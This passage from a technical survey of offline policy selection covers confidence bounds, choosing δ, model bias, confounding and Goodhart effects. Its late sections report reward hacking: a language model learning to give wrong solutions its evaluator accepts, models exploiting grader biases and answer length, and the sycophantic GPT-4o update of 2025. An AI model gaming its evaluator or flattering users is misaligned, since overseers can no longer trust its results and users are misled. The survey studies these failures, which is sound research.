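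Yang and colleagues got the best results by choosing the ranking with the best average score on the measure they cared about. To compute the averages, they drew possible values for all the candidates from the estimated distributions and scored every possible ranking against them. On a simulated robot arm, this method mostly improved the order of the top policies and made little difference to regret.

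Their comparison of ranking rules also isolates the effect of the rule better than the one on classification data, because every rule used the same estimated distributions. The classification experiments compared a lower bound from one estimator with a point estimate from another, so part of the difference may have come from the estimators.

### When no rule can choose well

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, picking the better of two policies is no easier than estimating how good either one is. The proof shows how to turn any reliable selection method into an estimation method.

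Selecting the better of two policies can't require much less data than estimating a policy's value, because we can use a selection method to estimate. Suppose we want to know the value of a policy π in some decision problem. We add a first step with two options: stop and receive a known reward r, or continue into the original problem. We then use the selection method to choose between a candidate that always stops, which is worth r, and one that always continues and then follows π. If it picks the one that continues, π is probably worth more than r, and we raise r. Otherwise we lower it. By halving the range of possible values each time, we can find the value of π to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about seven choices.

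The curse of long sequences therefore applies to selection too. With A actions and H steps, the number of trajectories needed can grow as fast as A^(H−1). With four actions, ten additional steps multiply that number by about a million. This limit applies to every selection rule, including greedy and lower-bound selection. Some problems are much easier. For instance, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct even when nobody can estimate their value.

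Liu and colleagues also tested policy selection on logs from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They sampled a million recorded steps, trained candidate policies on half, and used the other half to choose among them. They tried a standard method that learns a model of future rewards, a new method that checks each candidate's predictions for consistency, and a combination of the two. None consistently did better than choosing at random. In a separate test of 90 policies for each game, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The same methods often chose well on small control problems with better data coverage.

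Liu and colleagues did not test lower bounds on the Atari logs, and their theorem gives no reason to expect that bounds would have found the good policies. A valid bound would still help in such a case, because it would probably be too low to support any change and the user would keep the current policy, whereas greedy selection would still choose the policy with the highest estimate.

### The pull towards the behaviour policy

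Someone who distrusts noisy estimates will tend to keep doing what the behaviour policy did. How much they lose by doing so depends on how good that policy is.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses a simple version of this caution. It searches for the best policy in a model estimated from the log. But if the log has fewer than a set number of records of an action in some situation, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the current policy does.

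In tests on randomly generated decision problems with 50 states, ordinary greedy learning did better than the cautious method on small datasets when the current policy was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal performance. When the current policy was nine tenths of the way there, only the cautious methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Caution mostly delays improvement when the current policy is poor and easy to improve, but it helps protect a good policy, which is easily made worse.

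Bastani and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, make the trade-off explicit with a method they call inference-aware policy optimization. It looks for policies that have both a large expected gain over the behaviour policy and a good chance of passing a later test. The measure of the second goal is the expected z-score, which is the true gain divided by the standard error of its estimate. The procedure is:

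1. Train a model to predict the mean and variance of each user's outcome under each action.
2. Use the predictions to find the policies for which no alternative has a higher gain without a lower z-score, or a higher z-score without a lower gain. These form the frontier.
3. Choose one policy from the frontier and test it on separate data.

The policies on the frontier usually randomize. The calculation starts from the behaviour policy and gradually moves each user's probabilities towards the actions that look better. With two actions, the probabilities move at a speed proportional to the user's predicted gain divided by the variance of that estimate, so they move fastest for users whose gain is large and easy to measure.

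Because all situations in the two-action log are identical, moving half as far from the behaviour policy towards "always B" halves both the gain and its standard error. The z-score stays the same, so it gives no reason to make a small change. A trade-off appears only when users differ.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of users and a new action would add the same gain g in each. The first group's estimate has a z-score of 2.5. The second group's is five times as noisy, so its z-score is 0.5. Switching both groups completely gives a gain of 2g, but the z-score of the total is only 0.98, and the policy has a 25% chance of passing a 5% test. The highest possible z-score is

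√(2.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.55,

which comes from switching the first group completely and moving the second only 4% of the way. The gain falls to 1.04g, but the chance of passing rises to 82%. If the user adopts only policies that pass, the average gain actually realized rises from about 0.51g to 0.85g. The more modest policy is the better choice for this user, even though it is worth only about half as much once adopted.

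An analyst can use the same formula to judge whether a test is worth running. For two actions, the best possible z-score is the square root of a sum over users, in which each user's term is their squared gain divided by the variance of its estimate. If that sum is too small, no policy is likely to pass. Adding users can only increase the sum, but it can lower the z-score of the policy with the highest expected gain, because that policy also changes the treatment of users whose outcomes are very noisy.

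Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a study that sent about 680,000 US pharmacy customers one of 22 text messages, or none, to encourage flu vaccination. Their model predicted that giving each person the message that looked best would raise the vaccination rate by 20%, but the estimated increase on the test data was only 3.5% and was not statistically significant. A policy from the frontier that randomized for about half the customers had about the same estimated improvement, and this was significant at the 95% level. Another policy, which randomized for everyone, had about half that estimated improvement, but it was significant at the 99% level.

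The model's predictions were far too high for the policies on the frontier too, so the method does not remove the optimizer's curse from the predicted gain. The significance levels also need care, because Bastani and colleagues seem to have picked these two policies after seeing the frontier's test results, while a real user would have to choose one before the test.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in US cities, with limits on how many each city could accept. When the city had no effect on a refugee's chance of finding work, the model still predicted large gains, but no policy on the frontier passed the test. When the city had a small effect, the policy with the highest predicted gain failed the test, but some policies on the frontier passed at the 99% level with similar gains.

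To choose a point on the frontier before the test, Bastani and colleagues suggest setting a limit ζ on the increase in squared standard error per unit of extra gain. For a hoped-for gain of λ and a required z-score of z, they recommend a limit below 2λ/z², which keeps the expected z-score at or above z if the model is right. But a policy whose expected z-score equals z passes only half the time. An 80% chance of passing at δ = 0.05 requires an expected z-score of 2.49 instead of 1.645.

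### Choosing δ

The usual 5% has no special justification, and a user can do better by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a candidate is better than the baseline by g with probability p. Otherwise it is no better, and adopting it costs h, including the work of deployment and any harm done before somebody reverses it. Let d be the gain g divided by its standard error, and let x be the estimated gain in standard errors. Then x averages d if the candidate is better and 0 if it is not, and adoption pays on average when

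p g φ(x − d) > (1 − p) h φ(x),

where φ is the standard normal density. Since φ(x − d)/φ(x) = exp(dx − d²/2), taking logarithms gives

x > d/2 + ln(R)/d, with R = (1 − p)h / (pg).

R is the ratio of the expected loss from adopting a useless policy to the expected loss from rejecting a good one. The best δ is the probability that x passes this threshold when there is no gain. The table uses d = 2.49, the amount of data that gives a good policy an 80% chance of passing at δ = 0.05.

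| R | Best δ | Chance that a better policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 98% |
| 1 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 27% |

A δ of 5% is best when R is about 2.7. The probabilities and costs will usually be rough guesses, but they are enough to tell an R of 0.1 from an R of 100.

The size of h depends heavily on whether the user can reverse the change. A website can replace a bad recommendation policy within hours of noticing a problem. Laroche and colleagues point out that many systems run on large numbers of separate devices that nobody can update quickly, and that in farming and clinical testing the results of a decision may take years to appear. A bad policy could then do damage for a long time, and h should include all the damage likely to occur before anyone notices. Severe harm calls for more test data as well as a lower δ, because a strict test on the same data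 would reject most good policies. To have an 80% chance of passing at δ = 0.001, "always B" needs about 18,000 test records instead of 7,200.

A user who can tolerate a small loss can lower the baseline instead of raising δ. A test that requires "always B" to be worth at least 0.48 instead of 0.50 needs about 5,000 records. The accepted risk is also easier to understand, because the user states both how large a loss is acceptable and how often a larger one may occur.

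A small live trial can make much of this caution unnecessary. In the two-action example, giving B to 150 users loses 7.5 successes on average if B is worth 0.45. If B is worth 0.60, the trial has an 80% chance of showing that B is better than 0.50. With a 5% probability that B is worth 0.60 and a 95% probability that it is worth 0.45, the trial's expected gain exceeds its expected loss once the policy serves about 1,600 more users.

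When users can run trials, a low estimated value is a weaker reason to reject a policy, and uncertainty can be a reason to try it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) proves that the optimistic rule matches the best possible worst-case loss for systems that start with a log and keep learning as they act. Lower-bound selection does badly in this setting when the best action has the fewest records, because it may never try that action. A sensible approach is to choose which policy to try by its mean or upper bound, and to require a good lower bound only before a full launch. This does not help when even a short trial could cause serious harm.

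The analyst should fix δ before seeing any bounds. Under a normal approximation, every candidate whose estimate is above the baseline passes at some δ below 50%. An analyst who raises δ until a candidate passes is therefore only checking whether its estimate is above the baseline, and the bound provides no protection.

Simulator results are a poor guide to choosing δ. When Laroche and colleagues tuned the 2015 safety test on a small grid, δ = 0.9 worked best. That setting guarantees only that a bad policy passes at most 90% of the time, yet the procedure was nearly safe in their experiment. They could try many values because they knew the true performance of every policy. A user with only a log doesn't know this, and should choose δ by weighing the harm each of the two mistakes would do.

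## Errors that a confidence bound cannot detect

A lower confidence bound allows only for the noise that comes from having a limited number of records. Let G(π) be how good a policy is at what the user actually wants, on the same scale as the recorded reward, and suppose the analyst fixed π before computing V̂ from fresh data. The estimate then differs from G by

V̂ − G = (V̂ − E[V̂]) + (E[V̂] − V) + (V − G),

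where E[V̂] is the average of the estimate over all possible logs. In order, the three terms are the sampling noise, the bias of the estimate, and the gap between the proxy reward and the goal. A proxy reward is what the system records and optimizes, such as clicks, when the user wants something else, such as satisfied customers. More records shrink the sampling noise, but they do not correct a faulty log, a wrong model or a badly chosen reward.

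### A wrong number in the log

Suppose the software behind the two-action log took B with probability 0.06, but a fault made it record 0.05. Each B success then gets a weight of 20 instead of 16.7, and the estimate for "always B" averages 0.54 instead of the true 0.45. The 95% normal bound exceeds the true value in about 19% of logs with 1,000 records, about 88% with 10,000, and practically all with 100,000. The bound is wrong more often with more data because it converges to 0.54.

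An analyst can catch this fault by counting the B records. A log of 10,000 records should contain about 500 of them, and this one would contain about 600, far more than chance could explain. In a log of 1,000 records, the count would be about 60 instead of 50, which is easy to overlook. The self-normalized estimate avoids this error because it divides by the actual number of B records. It would not fully correct a fault that affected only some kinds of user, so the analyst should compare the actual and expected counts separately for each kind.

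### Refugee matching

Resettlement agencies in the United States assign refugees to locations around the country. Researchers have proposed training a model on past arrivals to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment. They evaluated the new assignment by averaging the model's predictions for it, a method called model-based evaluation. The published gains range from 22% to 75%.

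In their 2026 paper, Bastani and colleagues tried the method in a simulation where no assignment could beat a random one. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score. Every location was full, so moving one refugee into a better location meant moving another out, and total expected employment was the same under every assignment. The researchers based the refugees' characteristics and the 43 locations on published figures, trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 new ones, and repeated the assignment and evaluation 250 times.

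Model-based evaluation produced stable estimates of gains of around 60%. All three kinds of prediction model overestimated the gains, and boosted decision trees did so the most. Importance weighting was unbiased, but with so many locations and only 1,000 refugees, it was too noisy to show that the gains were false.

The method is widespread. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the decision with the same model used to choose it. Nine gave confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization.

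One might hope to fix this by training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. That does remove the inflation caused by random errors, since the two models' random errors are independent. But if q̂(x, a) is the evaluating model's average prediction over possible training sets, the bias that remains is

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) [q̂(x, a) − r(x, a)],

which is the model's systematic error on the actions that the policy takes. If both models overrate the same actions, the policy will take those actions and the evaluating model will approve of them.

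Two models can share an error because both are too simple. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a treatment dose between 0 and 1 whose benefit rises in a straight line up to some dose and then falls steeply to zero at the maximum. Suppose the benefit peaks at 1 when the dose is 0.99. A straight line fitted to data on all doses explains about 96% of the variation in outcomes. The line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995, but the true benefit is zero. With enough data, every new sample gives the same line, so a second model fitted this way makes the same prediction.

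Regularization, which keeps a model's coefficients small to prevent overfitting, can have the same effect even when the model has the right form. Suppose there are two cities, nearly all past refugees went to the first, and employment depends on education but not on the city. The data barely show whether education helps in both cities or only in the first, and a common form of regularization splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then wrongly predicts that less educated refugees would do better in the second city. It still predicts accurately for past refugees because almost none of them went there. This error does eventually disappear if the log keeps growing and the second city keeps receiving its share of refugees.

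When Bastani and colleagues evaluated the simulated assignments with models retrained on resampled data, the regression model's bias did not shrink, and the boosted trees' bias shrank but remained large. A third kind of model lost most of its bias in this simulation but not in other versions of it.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not prove that the real assignments were useless. The team that proposed those assignments has since re-evaluated them with importance weights in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). The original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an actual employment rate of 33.7%. On the same data, importance weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and a doubly robust estimate gave 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6). Across ten variations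 of the data, the assignment method and the probabilities, all 30 such estimates were positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the intervals extended below zero.

These results are evidence that at least some of the gain is real, but they are weaker evidence than 30 independent positive estimates would be, because the variations reuse many of the same refugees. The size of the gain remains very uncertain. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, since regularization pulls predictions towards the average. Model bias can therefore go in either direction, and nobody can tell which from the model's predictions alone.

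Some of the variations also serve as a check on the action probabilities. Bansak and colleagues first calculated these probabilities from the overall share of refugees sent to each location, then estimated them from each refugee's characteristics. The two methods gave similar gains for most variations. For one that assigned refugees as they arrived, however, the doubly robust gain rose from 11.3 to 19.7 points. A change that large suggests that the estimated gain depends on how the analyst models past assignments.

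Analysts turn to model-based methods for long sequences because importance weights have enormous variance there. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that these methods have their own settings, which the analyst must also choose from data. An analyst who tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest estimate brings back the optimizer's curse.

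### Hidden causes and a changing environment

Doctors often act on things they don't write down. If they give a new drug mainly to patients who look strong, and strong patients recover more often anyway, the drug will seem more effective than it is. Reweighting the records cannot correct this, because the records do not show who looked strong. The problem does not arise when the actions were chosen by software that used only recorded information.

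The standard check is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that knowing the hidden cause would multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most a factor Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, there is no hidden cause. For any larger Γ, they calculate the lowest and highest possible values, given the data, of a policy and of its improvement over a baseline.

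Suppose doctors had chosen the actions in the two-action log, and that with unlimited records the success rates were 0.60 for B and 0.50 for A. With Γ = 1.5, the value of "always B" could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.73, while the value of "always A" could only be between 0.49 and 0.51. B's range is so wide because 95% of the patients did not get B, and a hidden cause could make them quite different from those who did. B's worst case falls to 0.50 at a Γ of about 1.26, so a hidden cause that changed the odds of getting B by about a quarter could explain B's whole apparent advantage.

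The right value of Γ cannot be estimated from the log and has to come from knowledge of how people made the decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting data that resolve the confounding if the range is wide. Confounding is a bigger problem for sequences of decisions. According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), estimates are almost always unreliable if a hidden cause can influence every step, even when its influence on each step is limited.

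A changing environment causes another bias. If B's success rate fell steadily from 0.55 to 0.35 while the log was growing, its average would be 0.45. A valid bound would lie below 0.45, but it could easily lie above the 0.35 that the next users would get. To check for this, an analyst can compare estimates from the earlier and later halves of the log, or choose a policy on older records and test it on newer ones, as Bansak and colleagues did. In this example, comparing the halves would require about 22,000 records for an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Neither check can detect a change that has not happened yet, so the policy also needs monitoring after launch.

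### Proxy errors under perfect estimation

Now suppose the analyst has unlimited records, correct probabilities and a stable environment, and so knows every candidate's proxy gain P over the current policy exactly. Write P = T + D, where T is the true gain and D is the proxy error. Suppose that across candidate policies T and D vary independently, with the same distribution around zero. Nothing about P then distinguishes T from D, so their expected values given P must be equal. Since they add up to P,

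E[T | P] = E[D | P] = P/2.

This is the regressional Goodhart effect again, with proxy error in place of sampling noise. If a bound shows a proxy gain of at least 0.06, the expected true gain is only about half the proxy gain, however many records there are. If the true gain T and the proxy error D are both normal with a standard deviation of 0.03, a policy with a proxy gain of exactly 0.03 has a 24% chance of being worse than the current policy at what the user wants, and one with a proxy gain of 0.06 has an 8% chance.

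Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional Goodhart effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, with Bayes' rule. Both are right, because Bayesian shrinkage can correct the forecast of the true gain but can't make the proxy more accurate. Shrinkage also requires the spread of the proxy's errors, which a log of proxy rewards does not contain. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true gains, only a fifth of a proxy gain would be real on average, but the log could look the same as one with smaller errors. Estimating the spread requires measuring the goal itself for at least some policies.

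### Extremal, causal and adversarial effects

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three more ways in which optimizing a measure can fail. Staying close to the behaviour policy gives some protection against each, but no guarantee.

The extremal effect occurs when a proxy measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in the extreme conditions that optimization produces. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a few self-driving cars meant to improve traffic flow. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter travel times. But cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. In all five simulated tasks they tested, unrestricted optimization of the proxy gave a worse true result than the starting policy.

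They also proved a lower limit on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

For one-step decisions, χ² is the mean squared importance weight minus 1, which also determines the effective sample size. With an r of 0.9 and a mean squared weight of 1.25, the formula guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.22 standard deviations. An analyst could estimate r by measuring the goal on a sample of the logged records.

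The formula also shows that mixing a one-step policy half and half with the starting policy halves both the proxy gain and √χ². The mixture therefore cannot lose as much as the one-step policy, but if the one-step policy has no guaranteed gain, neither does the mixture.

Over longer sequences, similar action probabilities may not even limit the loss. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the proxy included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the starting policy, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Limiting the change in action probabilities never improved the true result, while limiting the change in how often patients reached each state improved it a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each limit using the true reward, which an ordinary user could not do.

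The measure of closeness also matters. When developers train language models on a reward learned from human ratings, they commonly penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if very large proxy errors are not rare enough. Suppose the proxy error exceeds x with probability x⁻³. A policy that raises the chance of an error above one million to 1 in 100,000 gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, possibly with no benefit to the goal. Its divergence is only about 0.0003, though its mean squared weight is about 100 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a stricter distance, the Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited inflation. A reward with a fixed maximum also prevents it. Kwa and colleagues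 found no clear sign of such extreme errors in the two reward models they sampled.

In the causal Goodhart effect, the measure and the goal are correlated in the log, but changing the measure does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward may favour length, and optimizing it produces longer answers that are no better. Staying close to the behaviour policy limits how much longer the answers get, but even a small increase in length can raise the learned reward without improving the answers. An experimenter can test for this by padding a random subset of answers and asking people to judge the results.

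In the adversarial effect, someone with other aims responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. If a website starts to favour clicks, its sellers may write misleading titles. A small change in policy gives them less reason to do so, but writing a new title takes almost no effort. The log contains no evidence of how sellers will respond because it predates the change.

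The system in training can also learn to exploit its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model earned reward when an evaluator judged its solutions correct. Late in training, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted, and its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

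### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

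The evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, began to withdraw it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

OpenAI published no reward figures, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. But sampling noise was not the main problem. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, and might have made the case for launching look stronger.

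Controlled experiments show the same divergence more clearly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing kept gaining reward while their scores on separate quality tests began to fall. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers usually monitor the reward and the distance from the original model during training, and that neither reveals this decline.

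The separate test also has to measure the intended task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave graders biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Models that learned to exploit these biases got worse at the tasks they were being trained for, but some hardly declined on general benchmarks.

### Precision about the wrong quantity

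A tight bound can do harm if people take it as evidence about the goal. Bastani and colleagues see the greatest danger with a medium amount of data, as in refugee matching. That is enough to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but too little for an unbiased estimate to show convincingly that the model is wrong. A manager who sees a steady gain of 60% beside an unbiased estimate consistent with anything from a loss to a large gain will probably believe the 60%. A narrow interval around a proxy reward can be persuasive in the same way, even when the interval is valid.

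A valid lower confidence bound on the measured reward makes later failures easier to explain, because chance error in the log puts the bound above the policy's true value with probability at most δ. If the measured reward after launch is clearly below the bound, chance error in the log is an unlikely reason, and the analyst should look for wrong logging probabilities, hidden confounders or a changed environment. If the measured reward holds up but users complain, the more likely problem is that the reward is a poor proxy for what users value. Without a bound, a disappointing result after greedy selection could just as well come from the optimizer's curse.

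The width of the bound also indicates when to stop collecting records. With 100,000 records, the 95% normal bound for "always B" is about 0.015 below the estimate, and another 100,000 would reduce this gap to 0.011. But the recording fault in the earlier example shifted the estimate by 0.09. At that point, checking the logging code or asking a few hundred users whether they got what they wanted is likely to help more than doubling the log.
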